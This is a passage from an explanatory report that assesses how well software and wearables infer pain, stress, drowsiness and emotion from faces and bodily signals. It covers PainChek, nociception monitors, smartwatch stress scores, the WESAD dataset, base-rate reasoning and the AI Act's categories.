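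AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose and AU10 a raised upper lip, each rated from 0 to 5. AU43 is 1 if the eyes are closed and 0 if they are open. "Max" means that only the larger of the two ratings counts, so the highest possible score is 16. Raising the cheeks and tightening the eyelids use parts of the same muscle, so adding both ratings would count much the same movement twice. A face with a brow rating of 3, cheeks 2, eyelids 4, nose 1, lip 0 and closed eyes scores 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9.

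This score describes the face, as PERCLOS describes the eyelids, and expressions unrelated to pain also raise it. In a set of computer-generated portraits, Taati and colleagues found average scores of 2.9 for neutral faces, 4.3 for expressions such as talking and laughing, and 6.7 for expressions of pain.

Software can reproduce the facial formula's results fairly well. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes a model that reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for people without it. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random case of pain higher than a random case without pain, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ground truth in that test was the formula itself, so the result shows that the model can replace the human coders but doesn't show whether the coders were right about the pain. *Psychometric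 properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, reports correlations of only 0.12 to 0.46 in studies of whether facial coding measures what it is supposed to.

Researchers can also get labels by causing the pain themselves. In one public data set, experimenters applied heat to 90 healthy adults. According to *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, a 2022 model distinguished the strongest heat from no pain with 73.2 percent accuracy, then considered a leading result. These labels don't depend on anyone's reading of a face, but researchers have to assume that the heat hurt everyone who received it. A detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time on the easiest comparison will probably do worse on mild pain.

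### Bias across age, sex and skin colour

Taati and colleagues made their portraits to test for bias, because real recordings of older people in pain are scarce and hard to share. They generated a neutral and an expressive picture of each of 5,355 invented people, in two age groups and five ethnic groups. FaceReader, a commercial program that detects action units, failed to find a face in 11.4 percent of the pictures of Black people, compared with 1.0 percent for White people. The failure rate rose to 29.9 percent for Black faces showing pain. A hospital that relied on such software would lose more data about pain in Black patients than in White patients.

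They also tested a leading pain model for older adults, which compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person. Its AUC was lower for men than for women (0.67 against 0.75) and lower for old faces than for young ones (0.66 against 0.73), even though its training data included videos of older people. Some of these gaps may come from the image generator, which could draw pain less convincingly on some faces than on others. The pictures do seem at least partly realistic, because adding the older faces to the training data improved the model's average precision on real patients by 2.4 percentage points.

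The bias test used the instruction given to the image generator, such as "in pain", as the ground truth for each picture. The people in the pictures do not exist, so they felt nothing. A detector can therefore get every picture right by recognising an expression, and its score does not measure how often people with that expression are in pain.

### PainChek and patients with dementia

Nursing homes already use automated facial scoring on a large scale. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* analyses 2.1 million assessments of 89,230 residents who could not reliably report pain, all made between 2018 and 2023 with an app called PainChek. The app scans the face for three seconds to detect nine facial action units linked to pain. A staff member then checks for 33 other signs, such as groaning or resisting care. Each sign adds a point, and a total of 7 or more counts as pain.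 The AI therefore contributes at most 9 of the 42 possible points, and the rest depend on the staff member's judgement.

Sampson and colleagues tested PainChek on 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals, at rest and just after they had moved, for example from a bed to a chair. They compared its scores with those from PAINAD, a scale on which an observer rates breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the patient can be consoled. The scores had a correlation of 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. From this and other tests, they conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable for such patients.

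PAINAD and PainChek scores were correlated, but the two scales differed widely in how often they indicated pain. At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 25 of 63 patients (40 percent), while PainChek did so in 17 of 120 ratings (14 percent). Scores on two scales can be correlated even when the scales set very different thresholds for pain. The study cannot establish which threshold was better, because both scales record what an observer sees.

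Agreement between observers is also hard to judge. Two people using PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same category (none, mild, moderate or severe) 78 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.15, because nearly all the ratings were "none", which makes high agreement likely by chance. Another statistic designed for such lopsided data gave 0.76.

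About four in ten of the patients had mild or very mild dementia, and some of them could probably have said whether they were in pain. Comparing their answers with the scores would have tested whether PainChek tracks felt pain in at least part of the group. For patients who can't answer, researchers could check whether the score falls after a painkiller, though a drug that causes drowsiness might relax the face without relieving the pain. For now, a high score is a good reason for a nurse to look for a cause, but a low score is weak evidence that the patient is comfortable.

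### Measuring nociception under anaesthesia

General anaesthesia is the best case for separating the body's response from the experience. Doctors presume that the patient feels nothing, but the patient's nervous system still reacts to surgery, and the heart may speed up and the skin may sweat. These reactions help anaesthetists decide how much painkiller to give. *Variations of nociception level (NOL®) measurements during robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy* lists blood loss, the patient's position and heart drugs as factors that can disturb the usual signs of nociception.

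Nociception monitors are meant to improve on single signals by combining several. The Nociception Level (NOL) index uses a finger sensor to measure heart rate, heart rate variability, the strength of the pulse wave and skin conductance, according to *Intraoperative Nociception Monitoring Using the NoL Index*. Software turns these into a score from 0 to 100, and the manufacturer recommends treatment above 25.

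*Reliability of nociceptive monitors vs. standard practice during general anesthesia* (Widarsson Norbeck, Lindgren and colleagues, 2025) tested NOL and a monitor that uses only skin conductance on 49 patients in Sweden. The ground truth was a record of when staff did something that would normally hurt, such as pushing the jaw forward or inserting a breathing tube. At 75 percent specificity, sensitivity was 89 percent for NOL, 70 percent for skin conductance and 57 percent for heart rate alone.

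Some of the misses may not be errors, because a record of events shows what happened to the patient's tissue but not how strongly the nerves reacted. All the patients were receiving a strong opioid, so a flat reading could mean the drug was working. Cutting the skin raised the NOL score by a median of only 2 points, compared with 20 for inserting the tube, and the researchers suggest the small incisions were too mild to cause much response.

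Still, this test doesn't depend on what anyone felt. The word "nociception" doesn't refer to experience either, so both the measurement and its name can describe only the body's physical response. Manufacturers are not always careful to keep this distinction, and the skin-conductance monitor in the Swedish study is sold as the PainSensor.

The presumption that anaesthetised patients feel nothing may also be wrong for some of them. Anaesthetists often give a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who was aware could not move. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues kept this drug out of one forearm in 338 patients aged 18 to 40, and asked them to squeeze a hand shortly after the breathing tube went in. Thirty-seven, or 11 percent, responded. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports that about half of these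 patients also signalled that they were in pain, and that none remembered the commands afterwards. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a pooled analysis of 22 such studies, in which 35 percent of patients responded at some point.

These figures do not show that most anaesthetised patients are aware. In the study by Lennertz and colleagues, patients who received anaesthetic continuously before the breathing tube went in were less likely to respond. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* concludes only that a lack of movement cannot show where the processing of a command failed. But inserting a breathing tube is one of the events researchers use to test nociception monitors, so a rise in the score at that moment could correctly indicate nociception both in a patient who feels pain and in one who experiences nothing.

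### Nociception monitors in people who are awake

Awake patients' reports of their pain match the monitors' scores poorly. *Comparison between Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) and self-reported measures for diagnosing pain* (Baroni, Abreu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 studies covering 1,602 people. The ANI is another score from 0 to 100, computed from variation in the heartbeat, and a low value is supposed to mean more nociception. In recovery rooms, its pooled correlation with reported pain was −0.10, with an uncertainty range of −0.40 to 0.22, which includes no correlation. Results varied widely between studies. The correlation was −0.71 in a study of 74 patients and 0.07 in a study of 57 patients who had had brain surgery.

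One of the reviewed experiments suggests a reason for the poor match. Twenty students received painful, harmless and sham electric shocks. The ANI fell after the stimuli, but it could not distinguish the painful ones from the rest. People who are awake can be startled or brace themselves for a shock, and either reaction changes the heartbeat. Anaesthetised patients react this way much less, which may be why such monitors work better in the operating theatre.

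A weak correlation with felt pain is a failure in a device sold as a measure of pain, but not necessarily in one that claims only to measure nociception, because nociception and pain can each occur without the other. Better monitoring of nociception therefore does not guarantee that patients will hurt less. *Influence of Surgical Pleth Index-Guided Versus Conventional Analgesia on Opioid Consumption* cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which nociception monitors made no difference to pain scores after surgery, and only those that measured the pupils reduced the amount of opioid used.

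### What goes into a stress score

Many smartwatches also use heart rate variability as a main input to their stress scores. A surgical monitor can therefore label a change in heart rhythm "nociception" when a smartwatch would label the same change "stress".

In a resting person, the gaps between heartbeats vary slightly, partly in time with breathing, which is called heart rate variability. Under stress, the branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for action becomes more active and the calming branch less so, which makes the heart beat faster and more evenly. Skin conductance can rise within seconds because the same activating branch controls the sweat glands. Cortisol responds more slowly, and measuring it usually requires a saliva or blood sample.

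None of these signals is specific to stress. Exercise changes the heartbeat, and Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Multimodal Classification Algorithms for Emotional Stress Analysis with an ECG-Centered Framework*, note that temperature and humidity affect skin conductance. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, a review, notes that bodily and felt stress are distinct processes that occur over different timescales, so they often correlate only modestly.

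To train a detector, researchers usually create stress in a laboratory, for example by making people give a speech or do mental arithmetic in front of strangers. They then label all data recorded during the task as "stress" and all data from a rest period as "neutral". These labels are easy to produce and precisely timed but, like those from the hard memory task, they are correct only if the task stressed everyone.

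Li and Washington (2024), in *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition*, trained models on a well-known data set with about 36 minutes of recordings from each of 15 people. The models sorted the recordings into neutral, stress and amusement. Accuracy was 95 percent for models trained only on the person they were tested on, and 68 percent for models trained only on other people. A model trained on all 15 people reached 67 percent, although its training data included the person being tested.

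Even the 95 percent figure may not reflect stress. The models classified segments of 64 readings, taken at 700 readings a second, so each segment lasted less than a tenth of a second. That is too short to contain two heartbeats, let alone the variation between them. A model could instead have learned that a person's skin was warmer, or their posture different, during one part of the session, and then recognised later moments from that part without learning anything about stress.

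### Three months of watches and questionnaires

A test in daily life avoids this problem because stress doesn't occur at fixed times. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave students at Dutch universities a Garmin watch for 85 days and sent them four short surveys a day. Every three minutes, the watch computed a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, heart rate variability and movement. The researchers averaged the scores from the half hour around each survey and compared them with the student's answers, which were on a scale from 1 to 7.

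| | What students rated | What the watch estimated | Association |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Stress (730 students) | "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score | 0.026 |
| Tiredness (781 students) | "I feel tired right now" | "Body battery", an energy score | −0.082 |
| Sleep (709 students) | "Last night, I slept well" | Hours of sleep | 0.26 |

The associations compare each student with their own average. They are standardised, so 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The figure for tiredness should be negative, because a full "battery" is supposed to mean the person is rested.

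The watch's stress scores had almost no relationship to how stressed students said they were. If a student's own rating went from the lowest possible to the highest, the watch score would rise by about 3 points out of 100 on average. By comparison, evening scores were about 23 points higher than morning ones. For many students, the watch showed slightly less stress when they reported more. The researchers tried 15 ways of matching the scores to the surveys, and none changed the result much.

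Smaller studies also mostly find a weak link between wearable readings and reported stress. *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables* (Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) followed 39 adults for three months and found almost identical overnight heart rate variability whether or not people reported feeling stressed (63.5 and 63.1 milliseconds). Overnight readings could miss stress that had faded by bedtime. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that Garmin's stress score was only marginally useful for predicting felt stress and that heart rate alone did better. *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors* describes more encouraging results, including a chest-strap study in which heart rate variability dropped within ten minutes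 of reported stress, but concludes that the link is often small.

### Two explanations for the mismatch

One explanation is that the watch doesn't measure any kind of stress. Garmin's formula is secret, and Siepe and colleagues found a suspicious cut-off at 25, the highest score Garmin classes as "resting". They speculate that the software holds scores down to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. The self-reports also have weaknesses, since they came from a single question and most students reported little stress, which left less variation for the watch to track.

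Random error alone is unlikely to explain the result. If two measures have a true correlation of *r*, and *a* and *b* are the shares of their variation that are not random error, the observed correlation will be about *r* × √(*a* × *b*). If the true correlation between felt stress and the bodily response were 0.5, random error would have to make up about 95 percent of the variation in each of the watch's scores and the students' answers to reduce the observed correlation to 0.026. Systematic faults, such as the cut-off, could reduce it further, but this formula does not cover them.

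The other explanation is that the watch does measure a bodily response, but that this response differs from feeling stressed. A pounding heart can come from excitement as well as worry. In a study that Siepe and colleagues cite, the same model of watch showed raised stress scores after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Their bodies were presumably reacting to the vaccine, and they had no reason to feel stressed. Siepe and colleagues also cite a 2012 review of laboratory experiments, where felt and bodily stress sometimes overlap little even with better equipment.

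If the first explanation is right, the score is faulty, and renaming it "physiological strain" instead of "stress" would not help. The manufacturer would have to fix or withdraw it. If the second is right, the score may be accurate but misnamed, and "arousal" would be a better name. A worker could then truthfully say "I'm fine" while a properly working watch shows 80. Either way, an employer has no good grounds for using the score to overrule the worker.

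To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to compare the score with bodily measurements that are not part of its formula. The 2025 comparison found that Garmin's score correlates with heart rate and heart rate variability, but this is not enough because the score is calculated from them. A better test would measure cortisol and skin conductance while people did an upsetting task, played an exciting game and watched a dull film. If the score followed neither these measurements nor people's ratings, the device would be at fault. If the score and skin conductance both rose as much during the game as during the upsetting task, the score would be measuring arousal. The word "stress" in its everyday sense would be justified only if, among people whose bodies were equally aroused, the score was higher in those who felt more stressed.

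## Whether faces and bodily signals identify particular emotions

Even a watch that measured arousal perfectly couldn't distinguish anger from fear or excitement. Companies that sell emotion recognition say their software can make such distinctions, usually from the face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) cites a Microsoft service that offered to detect seven emotions, including anger, contempt and fear, on the grounds that people in every culture show them with particular facial expressions. If that were true, software could detect anger from the face much as it detects sleep from bodily signals.

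### From a scowl to anger

Reverse inference means reasoning back from an observed signal to the mental state that may have caused it. An app that reports sadness because someone frowned has made a reverse inference. The usual mistake is to confuse how often angry people scowl with how often scowling people are angry. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(anger | flag) = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

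The left side is the probability that a person is angry, given that the detector has flagged them. The base rate is the overall share of people who are angry.

When an emotion is uncommon, the reliability of a signal for detecting it depends mostly on how often the signal occurs without the emotion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 airline passengers are angry, a base rate of 5 percent. A detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity flags 40 of the angry passengers and 190 of the other 950, so only about 17 percent of its flags are right. If specificity rises to 99 percent, the false flags fall to about 10, and about 81 percent of flags are right. If sensitivity rises to 99 percent while specificity stays at 80 percent, only about 21 percent are right.

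The same caution applies to brain scans. Horiuchi cites the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's argument that activity in a brain region is weak evidence of a particular mental process if many other processes also activate that region, and that the conclusion also depends on how likely the process was beforehand.

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for reading an emotion from a face. People in that emotional state must usually make the expression (reliability) and rarely make it otherwise (specificity). Both patterns must hold across people and situations (generalisability). The people studied must also have actually been in that state (validity), a condition researchers almost never test.

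### How often faces match feelings

Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in adults, children, infants and people blind from birth. Their main figures for adults come from a meta-analysis that pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted expression in 19 percent of emotional episodes. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32. Most such research uses participants' own reports to label the emotion, but some studies rely on observers or on the scientist's assumption that, for example, a spider will cause fear.

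Much less is known about specificity, because most studies did not report how often people made the expression without feeling the emotion. Barrett says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* puts the figure at about 35 percent, counting partial scowls. By Bayes' rule, if people are angry 5 percent of the time and scowl in 25 percent of those cases, a scowl would mean anger half the time only if people scowled no more than about 1.3 percent of the time when they were not angry. The real rate is probably higher, since people also scowl during ordinary activities such as reading email.

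Psychologists have long treated the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. In one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, only 8 of 55 judo fighters smiled this way after winning a match, and all eight did so while interacting with someone. In that study and a follow-up, contact with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

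Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that the average co-occurrence of emotion and expression was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The intensity of the expression correlated at 0.30 with the reported intensity of the emotion. They conclude that the six emotions they studied do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

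*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argues that it would have been larger if the main analyses had included studies that compared the same person's face at different times. That criticism is reasonable, but the dispute is partly about what "reliably" means. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions affect faces, but it leaves about 91 percent of the variation unexplained, so an employer could not use it to determine whether a particular worker is angry.

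Even a perfect record of a person's facial movements would not show why the person made them. Detection was also imperfect in a 2017 contest, where programs that detected facial movements in everyday photographs were less than 83 percent accurate when compared with expert coders. Programs have presumably improved since then.

### Heart, breath and skin

People can partly control their faces but have much less control over their hearts and sweat glands. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of 8,443 adults to test whether each emotion has its own pattern of changes in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates these organs. The researchers in those studies labeled responses by the emotion they set out to cause, for example with a film. Only some studies checked that label against what participants said they felt.

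The body responds to emotion. Of the 35 comparisons with enough data, 22 showed a change from the resting level. But different emotions often produced similar changes. Brief rises in skin conductance averaged 0.45 standard deviations in anger, 0.48 in disgust, 0.50 in happiness and 0.61 in fear. Heart rate rose by 0.52 standard deviations in anger and 0.49 in fear. Breathing rate seems more promising for telling emotions apart, with a rise of 1.47 in anger and 0.91 in fear, but the figure for anger rests on five results from 109 people, and those results varied widely.

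Several signals together might distinguish emotions that no single signal can, so Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier on all the measurements at once. It correctly labelled many cases of anger, but it also labelled other emotions as anger at almost the same rate. By Bayes' rule, the label was therefore little evidence of anger. The test was weak, however, because the classifier sorted study averages instead of individual people, and the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values.

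Repeated experiments provide stronger evidence. Two experiments from 2010 and 2013 used the same music and films, and in each one the researchers found patterns of bodily signals that distinguished the emotions, but the patterns did not match between experiments. Barrett was a senior author of this analysis and lead author of the review of faces, and her theory of constructed emotion predicts the variation that both describe. Critics may reasonably want other groups to repeat the work, but her theory is unlikely to have biased this result, because other researchers found the mismatched patterns.

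### Evidence that expressions and bodily signals are more informative

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021) used neural networks to look for 16 kinds of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and to identify each video's context, such as a wedding or a sporting competition. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and these associations were 70 percent preserved across 12 regions of the world. This consistency is hard to explain if facial expressions are arbitrary or purely local customs.

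However, the networks learned to label expressions from human raters, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. A facial expression common at weddings in many countries could express joy, politeness to relatives or readiness for a photograph. Most people in online videos have also watched many videos of others, which might explain some of the agreement. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, they found no study that had measured spontaneous expressions of emotion in small, remote societies. The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, one such society, interpret the wide-eyed gasp usually associated with fear as a sign of threat or anger.

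People in different countries seem to share ideas about what an angry face looks like. Barrett and colleagues describe a study in which students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed the expressions they thought they made when feeling different emotions. Their poses for anger, fear and surprise had much in common. But people match the expression predicted for an emotion more closely when posing it than when feeling it, so a detector that does well on posed photographs may have learned what people think anger looks like instead of how angry people look.

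Even professional actors vary in their facial expressions for the same emotion when portraying detailed scenarios. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to such scenarios, using other people's ratings of the scenarios as labels for 13 emotions. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately reliable and specific.

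A newer study, *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, tracked bodily signals in healthy older adults as they watched short films intended to evoke five emotions. Certain bodily states occurred more often during some films than others, as would be expected if emotions differ in the body. The researchers again used the intended emotion as the label. Everyone watched the films in the same order, so tiredness or another effect of the order could have influenced the results.

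*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how researchers who train emotion classifiers usually choose the categories first, then pick films, music or scenarios that should evoke typical cases and keep the categories as distinct as possible. A classifier trained this way may distinguish responses to a frightening film from responses to a sad one very well, but miss the anger of someone who goes quiet in a meeting.

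### Models that learn from listeners

Many emotion data sets contain only observers' labels, because it is easier to pay people to rate a recording than to find out what the speaker felt. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how this affects models. They trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for activation (also called arousal) and valence, then tested them on 273 monologues by people who had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards.

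On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the voice model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings of activation but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. On valence, most models scored about 0.3 against the speakers. Human listeners agreed with the speakers no better, scoring −0.04 on activation and 0.30 on valence. The models had learned how people sound to others, which was almost useless for estimating activation, or how excited the speakers said they felt.

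Agreement between performers' ratings of themselves and observers' ratings was higher in a set of acted conversations, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. But the performers rated themselves after watching the recordings, so they were partly judging their own performance as observers.

The models did much better when people talked about things that mattered to them. For the most significant material, a language model's estimates of valence reached 0.8 agreement with the speakers' own ratings. The model worked only from transcripts, and it had also decided which material was significant. Someone who describes losing a parent has largely told the listener how they feel. The study's best result therefore came from the speakers' words, which the AI Act does not count as biometric data.

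*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) reports that a multimodal model, which handles images or video as well as text, captured the way the brain organises emotions more accurately than people's own reports did. But the model was given emotional videos to assess, not the people watching them. It may be very good at estimating what a clip tends to make people feel without being able to tell from a viewer's face whether that viewer felt it.

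### Four relations between a signal and a state

In 1990, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary proposed a scheme that helps to compare signals from the eyelids with scowls. It sorts signals by whether they occur with only one state or several, and by whether the link holds across situations or only in some.

| | Link holds only in some situations | Link holds across situations |
|---|---|---|
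| Signal also has other causes | Outcome | Concomitant |
| Signal occurs only with this state | Marker | Invariant |

An invariant would be the ideal signal for a detector, because it would appear whenever the person was in the state and never otherwise. A marker is equally good, but only in a limited setting, such as a particular laboratory task. A concomitant accompanies the state in every setting but also has other causes, so its absence is more informative than its presence. An outcome is the weakest of the four.

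Slow eyelid closure is nearly a marker of failing alertness in a laboratory where researchers keep people awake and control the light. On the road it is only an outcome, because it has other causes and some impaired drivers do not show it.

Skin conductance is best classed as a concomitant of arousal. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* describes it as more closely tied to arousal than to whether a feeling is pleasant, though heat and humidity also affect it. It may also be a concomitant of anger, since it rose fairly consistently across studies of anger. But it would not help identify anger, because it rises about as much when people are happy or disgusted.

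A scowl can be an outcome of anger, but people often feel angry without scowling and scowl without feeling angry. None of the studies described here found a marker of a particular emotion that other researchers could replicate, let alone an invariant one.

A signal's category also depends on what is being inferred from it. Closed eyes are only an outcome of drowsiness, since people close their eyes for other reasons too, but they are an invariant of not seeing the road.

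### How much context helps

Context can rule out other causes of a signal. If a camera also records that the sun is low, software can discount a squint, which improves specificity. Context can also change the base rate. Suppose the airline puts its detector at the complaints desk, where half the passengers are angry, and its sensitivity and specificity are still 80 percent. Out of 100 passengers, it flags 40 who are angry and 10 who are not, so 80 percent of its flags are correct, up from 17 percent.

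The detector flags 80 percent of angry people and 20 percent of others, so a flag multiplies the odds of anger by four both on the plane and at the desk. The face therefore provides equally strong evidence in both places. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19 on the plane and from 1:1 to 4:1 at the desk. A flagged passenger is more likely to be angry at the desk only because passengers there are more likely to be angry to begin with.

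Human observers use context too. In the study of actors, people who saw the scenario with the photograph judged the emotion differently from people who saw only the photograph. Language models can supply some of the same background. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* that these models bring extensive knowledge of the world to emotion recognition, but still consider variation between people and contexts one of the field's main challenges.

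An estimate that uses context can still be a reading of the body if the bodily signal changes the answer. Researchers can check this by hiding the face or withholding the sensor data. If accuracy hardly falls, the system is relying mostly on the situation. At the complaints desk, for example, a system with no camera could label everyone angry and be right half the time.

Some data sets make it easy to mistake guessing from the situation for a reading of the body. In *Estimating Systemic Cognitive States from a Mixture of Physiological and Brain Signals*, Scheutz, Aeron and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity, heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and pupil size in a driving simulator. They tried to detect states such as distraction, mind-wandering and a sense of urgency in people the models had not been trained on. The models had only modest success, and the researchers suggest adding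 information about the task. But they had also based the labels on the task, associating urgency with being close to other cars, for example, and mind-wandering with ordinary driving. A model given information about the traffic could reproduce many of those labels without any data from the driver, so higher accuracy would not show that it had detected what the driver felt.

Relying on context also disadvantages people who do not fit it. The detector is no more likely to flag a calm passenger as angry at the complaints desk than on the plane. But staff at the desk have better reason to trust its flags, so a calm passenger who is flagged there will find it harder to convince them of the mistake.

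### A difference of kind or of specificity

Drowsiness detectors depend on base rates just as anger detectors do, as in the earlier example of flagged driving minutes. The time of night changes how common drowsiness is, as being at a complaints desk changes how common anger is. Both detectors make reverse inferences, from a physical sign back to a state. Eyelids are better evidence of drowsiness than scowls are of anger because the link is more reliable and more specific.

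Whether an inference is physiological or mental depends on what the system concludes about the person. The specificity of the signal affects how well the evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't change the kind of inference being made. Suppose researchers discovered a hormone that rose whenever someone was angry and at no other time. A detector based on it would be more accurate than any drowsiness camera, but it would still infer a mental state, because anger is felt and directed at something. Similarly, dry air can cause eyelid closure, but that doesn't make eyelid closure a mental measure.

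Discovering such a hormone would be difficult because researchers would first need to know who was angry. Barrett and colleagues point out that every measure of emotion depends at some stage on human judgement, whether by the participant, an observer or the scientist. Researchers who study alertness can avoid much of this problem by counting missed signals. The AI Act groups pain with fatigue, although pain has no such test.

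## Whether a detector built for one state can be kept from revealing others

A camera that reports only drowsiness still films the whole face, and a wristband that reports only stress records a heartbeat that also changes with excitement. So even if fatigue is a physical state, a fatigue detector may hold information about moods. That information could be in the system's output, in its internal features (the numbers the software computes between the camera image and the output), or in the recordings the company stores. Even if the output is just the word "drowsy", the features can carry the driver's expression, and the recordings can let someone look for signs of depression years later.

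### One data set under three names

Stress researchers often use recordings that others made to study emotion. Zhang and colleagues explain that stress and strong emotions both raise arousal. Three of the five "stress" databases they compare consist of recordings of people watching emotional videos.

The most popular shared data set is WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection), which Li and Washington also used. According to *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in college students, around 80 percent of the studies that relied on existing data used WESAD.

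*Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of 15 people, 12 of them men, who wore a chest strap and a wristband. The participants read magazines for 20 minutes (baseline) and watched funny clips for about six and a half minutes (amusement). For the stress condition, they described their strengths and weaknesses to what they thought was a panel of human resources specialists, then counted down from 2,023 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. The labels came from these activities rather than from what participants said they felt.

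The best classifier distinguished stress from baseline and amusement with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for always choosing "not stress". When it had to distinguish all three conditions, its accuracy was 80 percent. It correctly identified 88 percent of the stress moments but only 35 percent of the amusement moments, and it classified 54 percent of the amusement moments as baseline and 11 percent as stress.

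The clips may not have amused participants much. Participants' average rating of their own arousal was 2.5 at baseline, 3.0 after the clips and 6.8 after the speech and arithmetic. The classifiers therefore separated one highly aroused state from two calm ones. The data cannot show whether they would mistake intense delight for stress, because no condition induced intense delight. Schmidt and colleagues also note that people spoke only in the stress condition. Breathing was the most useful single signal, so the classifiers may partly have detected talking.

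Newer models score higher. Hagos, Aryal and Burge (2026), in *From Stress to Affect*, report 99 percent accuracy on the three conditions, though they cannot rule out that their models picked up cues from the activities. They give accuracies of both 91 and 98 percent for the same model using only the wristband. *Cross-Modality Investigation on WESAD Stress Classification* (2025) reports accuracies between 55 and 83 percent on people who were not in the training data.

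Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, tested how much stress detection from skin conductance alone depends on the data set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, models trained on some WESAD participants scored 0.74 on the others, but models trained on four other stress data sets scored only 0.20 on WESAD. Much of what a classifier learns from WESAD seems to be specific to that experiment.

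Researchers also label the same recordings differently for different purposes. *Transformer-based Self-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning for Wearable Emotion Recognition* (2023) uses them for "stress detection" by merging baseline with amusement, and for "emotion recognition" by keeping the two separate. *Understanding Fatigue Through Biosignals* (Gabbi, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) lists WESAD as a data set on mental fatigue. The same ten minutes of speech and arithmetic could therefore help train both an emotion detector, which the AI Act restricts, and a fatigue detector, which it does not.

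Loose naming doesn't prove that the signals reveal several states. Data from people who rated their own feelings would be better evidence. Hagos and colleagues also used such a data set, in which 48 people watched video clips. Using the same model of wristband and a chest sensor, they classified pleasantness as high or low with 90 percent accuracy in people the model had not seen. If that result is replicated, stress sensors can detect pleasantness as well as arousal. But it is hard to reconcile with the pooled studies in which different emotions changed the body in similar ways, and each prediction used only 2.5 seconds of data. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) found that anxiety detectors did little better than chance (AUC 0.59 to 0.62) when the same people switched to a different activity.

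### What a network learns besides its task

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, showed that a neural network's features can contain much more information than its output. They trained a small network to classify gender from photographs of faces. They then trained a probe, a separate classifier that takes only the first network's features as input, to predict each person's race. The probe was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for always guessing the most common race. It did almost as well when the gender network had trained on faces of only one race. On another set of photographs, a probe was 34 percent accurate at identifying the person from among 500, compared with about 1 percent for guessing.

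Gender was almost uncorrelated with race or identity in these photographs, so neither was a useful shortcut for predicting gender. Song and Shmatikov found that the early layers of networks trained for different tasks were similar. They suggest that complicated images lead networks to learn general-purpose features, which can be used for other tasks. A drowsiness network trained on faces might retain information about expressions in the same way, but Song and Shmatikov did not test drowsiness or emotion.

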